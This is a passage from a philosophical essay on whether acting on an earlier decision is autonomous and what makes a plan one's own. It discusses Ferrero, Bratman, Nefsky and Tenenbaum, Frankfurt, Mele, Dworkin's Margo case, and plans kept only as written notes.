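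Nefsky and Tenenbaum doubt that the comparison supports (D). The interviewee doesn't need a second intention that interlocks with the first, because she can just keep the first. And if there is only one agent, whose outlook has supported both options all along, it's not clear what has broken down when she switches.

Bratman finally appeals to a concern with governing one's own life over time, which he thinks planners normally have for its own sake and not just for tidiness. This concern gives a planner some reason to stay with her first choice, even when the options are equally good. It can also help explain willpower at the party, though Bratman accepts that other concerns will sometimes outweigh it.

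The requirement then depends on how much a person cares about being constant, and the examples suggest that people care mainly when switching does harm. A young man who changed sides every week would be no use to his mother or to the Free French, whereas the customer's switching holds up the queue for a minute. Ferrero's policy explains that difference without implying that a single harmless switch is wrong.

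### Handing the thinking to an earlier self

Ferrero's positive account starts from the fact that people think better at some times than at others. Suppose that on her day off, a nurse decides to refuse any extra shift on Friday night. She has slept, and she has her rota and bank statement in front of her. On Friday evening, after she has worked twelve hours on the ward, her manager asks her to stay on.

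According to Ferrero, the nurse's decision gives her an exclusionary reason, Joseph Raz's term for a reason to leave certain other reasons out of one's deliberation. An exclusionary reason excludes the others without outweighing them, just as a chairman can rule a topic out of order without denying its importance. The nurse can therefore admit that she could use the money and still say no without going through the arguments again. Ferrero thinks a decision normally provides both a reason to do what one decided and an exclusionary reason to disregard everything else that bears on the choice. Following Raz, he calls this combination a protected reason. It is maximally protected because it excludes all the competing considerations.

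She needs some entitlement to do this, or she would be bowing to her earlier self blindly. On Ferrero's account the protected reason is valid if and only if it meets four conditions:

- When she decided, she had no disqualifying defect, such as irrationality or weakness of will.
- Her conditions for deliberating were good enough then and are no better now.
- She deliberated from the practical standpoint that she has now.
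- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated again in conditions as good as the earlier ones, and without any defect of rationality that she may have now.

The last condition has to depend on what she would conclude if she were rested, not just on what she would decide if she thought about it now. On Friday evening she is exhausted and might well agree to stay, which is why it was useful to decide earlier.

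The conditions also show when she should reconsider. If she has just learned that her rent is going up, and the news could change her conclusion, she is better informed than she was on her day off. If she has come to care much more about the ward, she made her decision from a standpoint she no longer has.

Ferrero's account does well on the two demands. The decision is effective, since without it the nurse might have said yes. It isn't manipulative, because it adds nothing to the merits of the case and only stands in for her assessment of them. The woman who hypnotised herself would have to undo the hypnosis, but the nurse can set her decision aside if she merely suspects that she misremembers it or decided badly. If someone challenges her, "because I decided to" isn't enough. She should be able to show that she was entitled to rely on the decision or else give the original reasons.

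Nefsky and Tenenbaum offer the diner's lunch as a counterexample. By noon she is hungry and probably has a much better idea of what she would enjoy, so she is better placed to deliberate than she was before. She also knows that she often changes her mind when she reconsiders lunch, so she has no reason to expect that she would reach the same conclusion. At least two of the four conditions therefore seem to fail, yet she seems perfectly autonomous if she walks over and orders the burrito.

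Ferrero could loosen the conditions, but Nefsky and Tenenbaum still don't think the diner has a protected reason. Suppose she remembers on the way that another restaurant has healthier food, and goes there. Ferrero might say that she wasted effort by reopening the question, but she might otherwise have spent that effort on something no more useful, such as humming a song. Nefsky and Tenenbaum also reject the objection that lunch is too trivial to be a fair test. Most of the decisions people carry out are minor, and autonomy can fail in minor matters. It would fail, for example, if the restaurant's commercials subliminally determined her choice every time.

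Ferrero's paper offers material for a reply. He presents his conditions as a standard implicit in our decisions, not as a description of what goes on in people's heads, and he expects many decisions to fall short of it. He also allows habits to take the place of decisions that meet it when we don't mind whether our conduct comes directly from our rational control at the time. We mind when we sign a contract or say "I do" at a wedding, but few people mind when they choose what to have for lunch.

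Ferrero's later rule about keeping intentions, from his 2012 paper, also helps with the walk. Under this rule, dropping a preserved intention is irrational only if the agent believes that her deliberative resources are scarce, that she has preserved the intention correctly, and that it is still warranted. Even then, she may replace it with one she thinks is equally well supported. A diner who thinks she has time and attention to spare can therefore reopen the question without being irrational.

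The reply works less well for the diner who never reopens the question. Ferrero has to say that she relies on an acceptable substitute for autonomous follow-through, whereas Nefsky and Tenenbaum treat her as a standard example of it. Ferrero's account fits the nurse much better, because the nurse has good reason to prefer her earlier judgement.

### Trust and entitlement

Edward Hinchman agrees that a decision pre-empts other reasons, but he rejects the appeal to evidence about what one would decide now. In a 2003 paper, as Ferrero summarises it, Hinchman argues that the later self is responding to a trustworthy earlier self. The nurse trusts her earlier decision much as she might trust a colleague's, without having to predict what she would decide if she deliberated again.

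Ferrero accepts that the agent trusts her earlier self but thinks this leaves the main question open. Trusting a verdict amounts to treating it as a reason to stop deliberating, so we still need to know what makes the earlier self worth trusting. Ferrero thinks it has to be something like his four conditions.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, adds a further standard for trust. When someone commits herself, he argues, she looks ahead both to the self who will act and to a still later self who will look back on how the deciding and the acting were related. In the nurse's case, this later self is the person who wakes up on Saturday. The idea develops Bratman's condition that it matters whether the agent will regret having followed through. Bratman uses the condition to distinguish the drinker from the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle. The drinker who sticks to one glass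 won't regret it the next day, but someone who drinks the toxin after she already has the money will. Hinchman thinks regret alone doesn't settle the matter, and he reworks the condition as a question about whether the agent can trust herself.

He also distinguishes two kinds of authority. When the nurse judges that she should refuse the shift, she claims deliberative authority, and others can challenge her to justify the judgement. When she commits herself to refusing, she claims executive authority, which depends on how she is related to herself over time. She could therefore have an unanswerable case against working on Friday and still be unable to rely on her own resolutions. Hinchman (2016) treats the backward look as part of intending something.

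This explains better than Ferrero does why breaking a resolution can feel like letting oneself down. It helps the nurse less on Friday evening, when she has to predict how the refusal will look to her on Saturday. To do that, she needs to know whether she decided in good conditions and whether anything has changed since, which are close to Ferrero's conditions.

Heeney (2019) argues in *Diachronic agency and practical entitlement* that a person who rationally decides to do something is entitled to do it at the appointed time. The decision's role is to preserve that entitlement, not to produce a new reason. The entitlement depends on how the sequence from deliberation to action preserves warrant. This is roughly like keeping a subtotal in your head while adding up a long bill. You can use the subtotal without justifying it again, and having reached it isn't extra evidence about the total.

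This kind of entitlement avoids the complaint about wrong reasons, because the reason to eat the burrito at noon is still that it will be delicious. It also doesn't support a bad decision, since an irrational decision has no warrant to pass on.

The arithmetic example also suggests an objection, because a subtotal doesn't go out of date but a plan for lunch can, if the restaurant closes or the diner feels ill. The entitlement must therefore lapse in some circumstances, and anyone defending it has to say which changes matter and how alert to them the diner must be. Heeney could reply that beliefs from memory raise the same difficulty, and that people generally rely on them without first proving that nothing has changed. If so, the diner may go ahead unless something suggests that she shouldn't. But that permission doesn't make it wrong for her to switch, so anyone who agrees with Bratman about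 shuffling will want more, while someone who sides with Ferrero probably won't.

### One agent who decides and acts

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think the puzzle behind these accounts doesn't exist. The diner acts autonomously at noon because she herself decided to have the burrito, and nobody else is giving her orders. They argue that the puzzle seems compelling only because it relies on two conceptions of agency that can't both be true.

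On one conception, an agent lasts through time. The puzzle arises only if this is true, because it concerns someone who decides at breakfast what she herself will do at noon. Another person can persuade, bribe or coerce her, but can't form an intention for her the way she can form one for herself.

On the time-slice conception, the diner at breakfast and the diner at noon are different agents. Following through on the earlier decision looks like submission only if they are. Nefsky and Tenenbaum find traces of this conception in how their opponents write. Paul asks why she should let herself be manipulated by the "dead hand of the past", and Velleman discusses how an earlier volition could become a later self's own. Bratman says that his talk of acting together with oneself is a metaphor and that there is only one agent. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that without the metaphor the problem seems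 to disappear.

They hold that a person acts autonomously if she does what she intended to do because she intended to do it, leaving aside cases where the intention causes the action by a strange route. On their view, how long she waited makes no difference. They test this by looking for a threat to autonomy that arises only when time passes between deciding and acting.

The diner could have changed her mind, but that is a weak reason to discount her earlier decision. Someone who decides to bake a cake right away might also have changed her mind if she had deliberated for longer, and deliberation has to stop somewhere.

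Temptation looks like a more promising case for giving weight to an earlier decision. A woman resolves to spend tomorrow evening finishing a quilt for her aunt. When her cousin invites her to karaoke, she chants "quilt for auntie!" to avoid thinking about the invitation. She is avoiding her own present judgement, which seems a strange way to be autonomous. Nefsky and Tenenbaum compare her to someone who drops a wedding ring into a cold, deep pool and dives straight in. He chants "must get the ring" for the same reason, although he made no plan beforehand.

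Self-manipulation can also happen in the moment. A host clearing the table can pour detergent over the leftovers with one hand while lifting a forkful to his mouth with the other.

Every action takes time. Someone walking to the library has to keep her intention for several blocks, and nobody thinks she needs a special reason at each corner to stick to the decision she made at her front door. If the diner's case is different, there must be some reason beyond the longer wait.

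The argument is persuasive about the diner, but Nefsky and Tenenbaum use it to claim only that we can explain autonomy without supposing that decisions generate reasons or requirements. Decisions may still sometimes generate them, so the nurse may have Ferrero's protected reason, and Paul may be right that breaking resolutions has a downside.

Part of the puzzle can also be restated without a second self. Ferrero says that the relevant standpoint is presumably that of an agent who lasts over time. He worries that a decision might work like a lit fuse, bringing about the action without any exercise of rational control when the time comes. That could happen to a single, continuing person. Nefsky and Tenenbaum would say that an intention that persists and moves her directly is nothing like a fuse, since rational control ordinarily consists in being guided by an intention. Their view is more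 convincing in the lunch and library cases. Ferrero's worry has more force when someone carries out an old plan so automatically that she wouldn't notice a good reason to stop.

### When it is unclear whether the agent is the same

"I was the one who decided" is a good answer only if it is true. Nefsky and Tenenbaum assume that the diner at noon is normally the same person as the diner at breakfast, without taking a position on what makes her the same person. That assumption is fair in a debate with Velleman, Paul, Bratman and Ferrero, who all accept that people last through time. But it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether the agent who decided is the same agent who now has to act.

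Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman comes close to such a case. As a young socialist, he intends to give away the land he will inherit, but he expects his ideals to fade by the time he has it. Ferrero says that no requirement on intentions applies across a change this massive and permanent, and that one can only deal with one's later conduct as if it were someone else's. Suppose the change has happened, and the middle-aged landowner wonders whether the old decision has any claim on him. Telling him that he is the same man doesn't settle much, because he can agree and still regard the decision as a stranger's.

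In ordinary cases, the agent is the same and her intention has persisted, and both facts support Nefsky and Tenenbaum's answer. The case of the man who forgot about Tai Chi shows that being the same agent isn't enough. It is harder to say whether a persisting intention would be enough if the agent were not the same, partly because the two may not be independent. On theories of personal identity that descend from John Locke, psychological connections make someone the same person over time, and Bratman points out that plans supply such connections. If he is right, we can't settle a doubtful case by first establishing that the agent is the same and then concluding that the intention is hers, because whether she is the same agent would depend partly on whether the intention has persisted and how it fits with the rest of her attitudes.

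Nefsky and Tenenbaum do have an argument for people who accept the time-slice conception. Being guided by one's own judgement takes time, so a momentary agent could be autonomous only through some relation to earlier momentary agents. The gap between breakfast and noon then raises no problem that the simplest action doesn't already raise. This is a good reason not to require that everything relevant to autonomy be present at the moment of acting. But it doesn't establish which relations to the past are good enough, since a person who follows a stranger's instructions also stands in a relation to an earlier decision.

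The other accounts depend to varying degrees on the earlier and later agent being the same. Paul's reason is weak for someone who doubts she will be around to benefit from a reputation with herself. Bratman's requirement applies only to a person who had the intention earlier and stayed confident of her grounds throughout. Heeney's account requires an unbroken sequence from deliberation to action.

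Ferrero's conditions are easier to apply in doubtful cases. An agent can ask whether whoever made the decision was thinking clearly, was in circumstances at least as good as hers, and decided from a standpoint she shares, without first working out whether that was her. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this makes acting on one's own decision like taking an expert's advice, which is a fair criticism in the diner's case. But advice may be the right comparison for an agent who can't tell whether she made the decision, or for an AI agent if nothing settles whether it is the one that planned the work. If the conditions are met, such an agent has good reason to follow the plan, but that doesn't make the plan the agent's own, since a friend who knew the agent well enough could meet them too.

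## What makes a plan the agent's own

An agent can have good reasons to follow a plan that isn't her own. Most philosophers who have tried to explain what makes a plan her own look at how her attitudes fit together, and many of them start from Harry Frankfurt's account. It is mainly about desires, but it applies fairly easily to plans.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires, or second-order desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave heroin so that she can understand her patients better, without wanting the craving to make her take the drug. If she wanted that too, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

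Frankfurt thinks that a person must have second-order volitions. He calls a creature without them a "wanton" and gives very young children as one example. A wanton may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him to act. The unwilling addict does care. He wants the drug (as Christian Rostbøll observes, he wouldn't be an addict otherwise), but he doesn't want to want it. When he takes it, he can sensibly claim that the force moving him isn't his own.

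A person can be at odds with a plan in the same way. Suppose a man has planned how to embarrass a colleague who took credit for his work. He has chosen the meeting and prepared the question that will show her up. He is ashamed of the plan and wishes he could stop adding to it. He made this plan, and it already guides what he does, but he doesn't identify with it.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, argues that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of how to respond to it. He can identify with the desire, which gives it some place among his priorities, however low, or dissociate himself from it, which gives it none. A father who feels a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves has no reason to fire his pistol, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. If the man at the office has dissociated himself from his plan, the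 fact that Thursday's meeting would be ideal for it gives him no reason to do anything on Thursday.

### Stopping the regress

Perhaps it is the man's shame that isn't really his. He may have picked it up from parents who thought standing up for oneself was vulgar. Gary Watson raised the general objection in 1975. A second-order volition is just another desire, so if a desire counts as the person's own only when a higher one supports it, a second-order volition needs support from a third-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series by making a "decisive commitment". Watson thought this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher.

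Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt through two further attempts. In the first, Frankfurt compares the person to someone checking a sum. Once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, there is no point in doing the sum again. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict among her desires can decide in favour of one, and her decision makes it fully her own. This explains why stopping needn't be arbitrary. But deciding is something she does, and we can still ask whether she stands behind the decision.

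By 1992 Frankfurt no longer thought that ending the series of endorsements takes an act. He thought the series ends when the person is satisfied, meaning only that nothing in her tends towards changing her condition. She doesn't have to approve of her condition or have any belief about it. In Frankfurt's words, "it is not necessary for him to do anything at all". Because satisfaction isn't a further attitude, it doesn't raise the question of whether she endorses it too.

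Others have tried to end the regress with an attitude that no agent could disown. The most promising candidate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), is the desire to govern oneself. But if that desire motivates everything a person does, it also motivates what she does when she fails to govern herself, so it can't explain what distinguishes those actions from self-governed ones.

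### Whether endorsement takes an act

The diner walks to the restaurant at noon without asking herself whether she endorses her plan. If endorsement requires a positive act at the time, the plan isn't her own, and neither is most of what anyone does in a day. A defender of this requirement could count the act she performed at breakfast. That would make the diner's plan her own, but not the plan of a commuter who has always caught the usual train without comparing it with anything. If not rejecting a plan is enough, both plans easily qualify. The choice between these two standards therefore settles most cases of acting without fresh thought, even when we know little else about them.

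Requiring an act also seems to ask too much of people. Peeters argues that someone who had to keep inspecting her motives would become obsessive and might forget to act. David Velleman compares Frankfurt's view with Freud's account of a patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the man's effort to disown the hatred made him ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas a person can dissociate himself from a desire he is fully aware of.

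Doing nothing may not be enough, however. Severe depression can leave a person with no inclination to change anything about herself, and Velleman doubts that this makes her remaining motives her own. Peeters adds that a satisfied person looks uncomfortably like a wanton, since neither is trying to change anything. Frankfurt answers that satisfaction mustn't be "wantonly unselfconscious", which suggests that the person needs some self-awareness. Peeters can't see how this is compatible with her doing nothing. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks the mistake is to base identification on a person's attitudes to her desires.

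In his later lectures, Frankfurt describes identification as a willing acceptance of one's attitudes, which he calls the default condition and which comes so easily that people generally don't notice it. He says a person may accept her attitudes "in weary resignation". That seems right for ordinary resignation. If a man long ago gave up hoping that anyone else would organise the family Christmas, and he orders the turkey again this year, he is still carrying out his own plan.

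Depression is a harder case because it may take away a person's ability to object. When it does, we can infer little from her silence. The most plausible version of the weaker requirement is therefore that the agent doesn't reject the plan and could have rejected it if it had felt wrong to her. The diner meets this condition, but the son who went along with his father's plan for the shop may not, if he has never felt able to question it.

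Frankfurt also distinguishes accepting a desire from caring about its object. Someone who idly flicks a crumb off the table does so willingly, but she wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. When she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it and is disposed to refresh the desire if it starts to fade. The diner's desire for lunch is closer to the crumb case. The woman who chanted "quilt for auntie!" to shut out the karaoke invitation was refreshing a desire, so on Frankfurt's account her chant is some evidence of how much the quilt mattered to her. A plan can be a person's own without her caring about it in this way, but she then has less to keep her to it if something more attractive comes along.

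### Policies about what counts as a reason

Bratman borrows Frankfurt's idea of where a person stands, but he emphasizes policies about how much weight to give various considerations when deliberating. The man at the office might have a policy of never treating his desire for revenge as a reason. He could still feel it, and even enjoy imagining his colleague's face, but he would give the desire no weight when deciding what to ask at the meeting.

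Watson could ask why this policy represents where the man stands any more than his desire for revenge does. Bratman answers that such policies connect a person's conduct over time. Because of the policy, the man handles Thursday's meeting as he handled a quarrel in the spring, and he can count on handling the next one the same way. Lockean theories of personal identity rely on connections of this kind. Bratman therefore sees the policy as more than another desire competing for control. It helps unify the life in which the man has all his desires, and this gives it authority without adding another level to the hierarchy.

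The policy can do this without the man thinking about it. Bratman holds that people can step back and reflect on their motives but don't have to do so every time they act autonomously. The reviewer of *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this aim reasonable but doesn't understand exactly how the policies are supposed to achieve it. Policies run into difficulty when people misread their own motives. If the man sincerely believes he is asking his question for the sake of accuracy, his policy about revenge won't stop him.

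Bratman's account gives a stronger reason to call the lunch plan the diner's own than the fact that she hasn't rejected it. She has settled ways of weighing money, health and pleasure, and a burrito at noon fits them, even if she has never thought about whether it does. The son in the shop is still a problem, because he might have a firm policy of giving his own ambitions no weight against his father's wishes. That policy would organise his life as thoroughly as any policy could, so the account seems to imply that the plan for the shop is his own. Some people will accept that result, since many dutiful children defer to their parents knowingly. Others will want to know how he came to have the policy.

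The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that a person can govern herself while defying her earlier plans, and even while rejecting the long-term values behind them. A careful saver who one day spends everything on a boat has acted out of character, but she may still have been governing herself. Bratman can reply that self-governance comes in degrees and that he is describing a fuller form of it than she managed that day. If so, a plan's fit with someone's policies is good evidence that the plan is her own, but a poor fit doesn't prove that it isn't.

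### The addict on the doorstep

Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, describes an addict who has resolved to give up drugs and hasn't abandoned the resolution. The addict nevertheless plans to buy more and goes to his dealer's house. There he feels an urge to leave, and he paces on the front step.

If the addict's resolution is pulling him away, leaving would return him to his better judgement. But if he runs away only because the dealer frightens him, as happens every time he comes, he hasn't returned to his resolution. He has failed to carry out his plan to buy drugs, and by the standards of that plan he has been weak-willed. Hinchman concludes that the plan has the rational stability of an intention, since otherwise giving in to the fear would not be irrational. Yet if the addict is divided against himself deeply enough, the plan does not count as his own.

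On Hinchman's reading, Bratman explains an intention's stability by what makes an action attributable to the agent, so he can't allow a stable intention in the addict's case. Hinchman thinks it is enough that the addict claims the plan as his. The addict does this by picturing a future in which he looks back on tonight without regret, telling himself it was just one more time. His resolution involves picturing a different future, in which he is glad to have stopped, so he can have both the plan and the resolution.

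Hinchman assumes for the sake of argument that deep ambivalence can stop an action from being attributable to someone, and a critic could deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers who describe unwilling addicts as bystanders to their own motives make them too much like people with involuntary tics. An addict who has put money aside and found out when the dealer is at home is clearly not a bystander. He is acting, and he may well be answerable for it, but he lacks a plan that represents where he stands. If we distinguish being answerable for an action from having such a plan, Hinchman's example shows that an intention can persist, guide further planning and resist temptation without being the agent's own in the sense relevant to endorsement.

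### Whether it matters where the plan came from

Frankfurt thinks a person makes a disposition her own by identifying with it, whether or not she caused herself to have it. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters partly because they helped to produce them. For Frankfurt, her responsibility depends on what she does with herself now. On his view, someone who inherited her grandmother's stubbornness and is content with it has taken responsibility for a trait she did nothing to create.

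A man who trained himself to be ruthless in business can later renounce the habit and struggle against it. He remains responsible for having acquired it, but on Frankfurt's view he is no longer responsible for its continued presence or for what it makes him do against his will.

One objection is that someone could brainwash a person into endorsing things. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a dean wishes that Beth, a gifted but easy-going philosopher, would work as hard as her colleague Ann. He has brainwashers give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. The next day Beth is as devoted to philosophy as Ann is and, on reflection, approves of her devotion. Frankfurt has no way to distinguish the two women, since their present attitudes match. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life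 and left her with values she can't shed.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund describe two other conditions of this kind. John Christman holds that a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she wouldn't reject it if she reflected, in a minimally rational way, on how she came to have it. In his early work, Gerald Dworkin held that a person who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if other people have influenced him so decisively that we aren't prepared to regard the choice as his. Dworkin's condition is nearly circular, because it is supposed to tell us when a choice is someone's own. Buss and Westlund think historical theories in general have trouble separating good influences from bad ones without relying on the idea of autonomy those theories are meant to explain.

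Suppose, in a simpler case than Beth's, that a neuroscientist plants a plan in a librarian while she is asleep. She wakes up intending to enrol on an evening course in Portuguese and assumes that she decided to do so last week. Over breakfast she thinks about the cost and the long bus ride, decides that it's a good idea, and enrols.

For Frankfurt, the plan is hers by the time she enrols, and probably as soon as she wakes if she feels no resistance to it. The historical theories don't clearly disagree that it is hers by enrolment. The neuroscientist left her values and judgement alone, and she used both at breakfast. She could have dropped the plan if she had disliked the bus ride, so she isn't stuck with it as Beth is with her new values. Even by Dworkin's early test, the neuroscientist's influence, much like a leaflet for the course left on the doormat, explains why she considered Portuguese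 but not why she approved of it.

Christman's test depends on how an agent would react to learning where her plan came from. If told about the neuroscientist, one librarian might feel sick at the thought of Portuguese and cancel, while another might call the police and still go to the first class. On Christman's view, the plan was never autonomously the first woman's, even though both women had spent the morning in the same way. That is an odd thing to say about the morning, when neither of them knew about the neuroscientist. It seems more natural to think that the first woman had a plan of her own and gave it up when she learned where it came from.

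The theories disagree more sharply when the neuroscientist intervenes further. If he makes the plan so firm that she couldn't abandon it whatever she thought of the bus ride, Mele has grounds for denying that it is hers. Frankfurt has no such grounds as long as she is content with the plan, because he thinks people can act freely on desires they couldn't have resisted. If the neuroscientist instead implants her approval along with the plan, so that she would have thought the course a good idea however long the journey was, Frankfurt would still have to call the plan hers.

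His best defence is that nobody is the sole source of their own values. He allows that causes outside a person's control, or even chance, might produce the harmony in her that he calls a free will. The librarian's other values came from her parents, her schools and the books that happened to be in the house. If an origin outside her control disqualified a plan, she would have no plans of her own. This is a good argument against requiring people to be the source of everything they endorse, but Mele doesn't require that. Parents who raise a child well leave her able to reconsider what they taught her. Someone who implants in the librarian both a conviction and an approval of it that no evidence can change takes away that ability, at least about Portuguese.

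The most reasonable position seems to be that an agent's approval makes a plan her own, whatever its origin, if the attitudes behind the approval are hers and she could have withheld it. History matters mainly when someone has tampered with the approval. Some cases remain hard because people sometimes accept and even defend choices they never made, so the librarian's approval at breakfast may have been a weaker check than it felt.

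A plan's origin is also evidence about whether the plan is a good one. When the librarian woke up, she assumed she had already compared Portuguese with other courses. If she learns that she never did, she loses a reason to trust the plan and should look more carefully at the other courses. This may explain some of people's unease about planted plans, and Frankfurt can accept that part of it without changing his view.

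### Plans that meet changed values

The librarian's values stayed the same overnight while somebody added a plan, but a person's values can also change while her written plan stays the same. Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who expects to lose his ideals, signs a document that will give away his land when he inherits it, and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

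When the middle-aged man asks, the plan is clearly not his by any of the standards above. He rejects it after reflection, and his present policies are against it. Nobody planted his new outlook. His wife may still feel bound by her promise to the young man, but she can't honestly tell her husband that she is only helping him do what he wants. Like Ulysses's ropes, the document holds him to an earlier decision against his present will.

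Expecting to regret a plan doesn't always prevent someone from making it wholeheartedly. In one of Hinchman's examples, a man is about to join a cult that he knows will make him hate his parents. He decides to spend a week with them first, to show them how much he loves them. He expects to regret the visit for the rest of his life, but that has no bearing on whether he should go, since his regret will come only from values he has no reason to adopt. Hinchman thinks the same about less dramatic changes, such as becoming narrow-mindedly conservative with age. The nobleman's situation is more difficult because he won't own the land until he has stopped wanting to give it away, whereas the son carries out his plan while he still loves his parents.

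Jennifer Morton (2013), in *Deliberating for Our Far Future Selves*, asks when anyone is entitled to make decisions that far ahead. Writing a book, for example, may take years. She argues that one must be confident that one's future self will see the force of its reasons as one sees it now. Knowing what those reasons will be isn't enough, and neither is being the same person. Her requirement applies to someone making a decision, whereas Ferrero's requirement of a shared standpoint applies to someone looking back at one. The young nobleman doesn't meet Morton's requirement, since he expects to stop seeing the force of his reasons. Even if Christine Korsgaard is right that acting at all requires a person to make herself into a unified agent, that wouldn't give him the confidence Morton requires.

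Morton's condition allows a person to plan for a future in which she will be very different. A twenty-five-year-old who starts a pension may have no idea what she will care about at seventy, but she can be fairly sure that she will see the point of having money. The nobleman's plan is a problem because it makes sense only to someone who holds the ideals he expects to lose.

Advance directives, in which people state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide, raise the same issue in hospitals. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed them in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches, painting, and mystery novels in which she kept losing her place, and a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier,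 when she was well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might develop once she had dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

Dworkin thinks the doctors should respect the directive. People have an interest in pleasant experiences, but they also have what he calls critical interests, which are interests in their lives going well as a whole by their own standards. Autonomy matters because it allows people to shape their lives by those standards. Margo can no longer do this, so nothing she wants now amounts to a new decision that could cancel the old one.

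The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser disagrees. She argues that many people take life as it comes and don't think of it as a story that needs the right ending. Those who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and they can't revise their decision after finding out. Above all, the woman with dementia is enjoying her life and would lose it for the sake of a concern she can no longer understand. Dresser has also drawn on Parfit's work to ask whether a patient with so few psychological links to the person who signed is still that person.

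The dispute depends partly on the extent to which Margo still has a standpoint of her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnieszka Jaworska holds that caring about things in a way that organises one's emotions is enough to make someone a self capable of autonomous self-governance, though not enough to make any particular choice an expression of autonomy. If Margo still cares about her painting in this way, Dworkin is too quick to assume that only her earlier self, who signed the form, had a standpoint worth consulting.

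Neither Dworkin nor Dresser needs to claim that the directive is Margo's present intention. She may not remember it, and she couldn't endorse it if someone read it to her. Dworkin's case for following it rests entirely on who wrote it and on her inability to replace it. That argument wouldn't help the young nobleman, because the middle-aged landowner can make a new decision and has made one.

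## When the plan survives only as a written record

Margo's directive has outlasted everything in her that once supported it. Most people who find an old plan in their own handwriting retain more of the original decision than she does, though how much varies a good deal.

### What the reader of a note still has

Suppose a woman decides on Sunday to leave her choir. She writes "tell Ruth I'm leaving" on a card and props it against the kettle. On Wednesday she still means to leave but has been busy with other things. The card reminds her, as the church bells reminded the diner, and she picks up the phone. She is acting on the intention she formed on Sunday, which she would still have had if the card had slipped behind the fridge.

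She might instead have forgotten the plan entirely. When she reads the card, she remembers it, along with the late rehearsals and the quarrel over the Christmas programme, and leaving seems settled again. It isn't obvious whether her intention was dormant or she has just formed it again. She had probably kept it as a disposition if any mention of the choir would have brought it back, but if only the card could have, it is more natural to say that the intention had lapsed. Either way, she remembers her thinking from Sunday and can see whether it still persuades her.

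Now suppose an illness has wiped out her memory of the whole week. She recognises her handwriting, but she can't remember deciding to leave or think why she would have wanted to. If she rings Ruth, she is relying only on the card.

The card and the phone call are the same each time, so an onlooker couldn't tell whether her intention had persisted. Her own recollection isn't a perfect guide either. Radiolab's *Clive* (2010) retells an experiment in which the neurologist Claparède hid a thumbtack in his palm and pricked a patient with amnesia as they shook hands. The next day the patient didn't recognise him, but she hesitated when he held out his hand. Something had lasted in her that she couldn't have reported, though wariness of a pinprick is much simpler than a plan to leave a choir.

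### A record in place of a memory

Ferrero treats memory and written records alike. On his account, an agent can normally let her memory of a decision, "or any other reliable record of it", stand in for the decision she would reach by deliberating again, provided she is warranted in trusting both the record and the judgement behind it.

The man in the park forgot his decision to take up Tai Chi and later remembered only that he had made it. If he had forgotten even that but found "sign up for Tai Chi" in his phone, his position would be much the same, except that he would also be relying on the entry being his and being serious. In either case, he would be taking his earlier self's word for it, as he might take an expert's. Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept this description of him but not of ordinary cases, in which the intention has lasted and the agent needs no substitute for it.

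The two sides are closer on the phone entry than they look. Ferrero says that someone who accepts a past decision is in the same position as if she had just decided for the first time. That seems right about the man with the phone, who forms a new intention based on an old verdict. Ferrero's account explains when he would be justified in forming it, but gives us no reason to think that the old intention was stored in the phone.

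The man in Nefsky and Tenenbaum's story may well not be justified in relying on his entry about Tai Chi, which had never appealed to him before the afternoon he made the plan. Ferrero's conditions include a reasonable expectation of reaching the same conclusion again, and a sudden whim is poor evidence that he would. An entry about seeing the dentist would be better evidence, because he could guess that he had made it for a toothache, which rarely goes away by itself.

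### A step without its reasons

Deciding ahead depends on one's reasons staying much the same until the time comes. Ferrero (2006) argues in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* that this stability entitles people to rely on their memory of having deliberated. Someone whose note says only what to do can't check whether the reasons have been stable, because she doesn't know what they were.

Suppose a café owner finds a note in his own handwriting, "don't renew with Hallam's", about the firm that supplies his bread. Hallam's then rings to offer him ten per cent off. The discount is important if he decided against the firm because of its prices, but it hardly matters if he did so because two deliveries arrived mouldy. He may even have known about the discount when he wrote the note. He can't tell from the note whether the offer gives him a new reason to reconsider.

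He then notices that Hallam's depot is forty miles away, which seems to be another reason not to renew. But he can't simply add this to the weight he gives the note, because the distance may be why he wrote the note, in which case he would be counting it twice. People run into the same problem when they combine an expert's verdict with evidence that the expert may already have considered.

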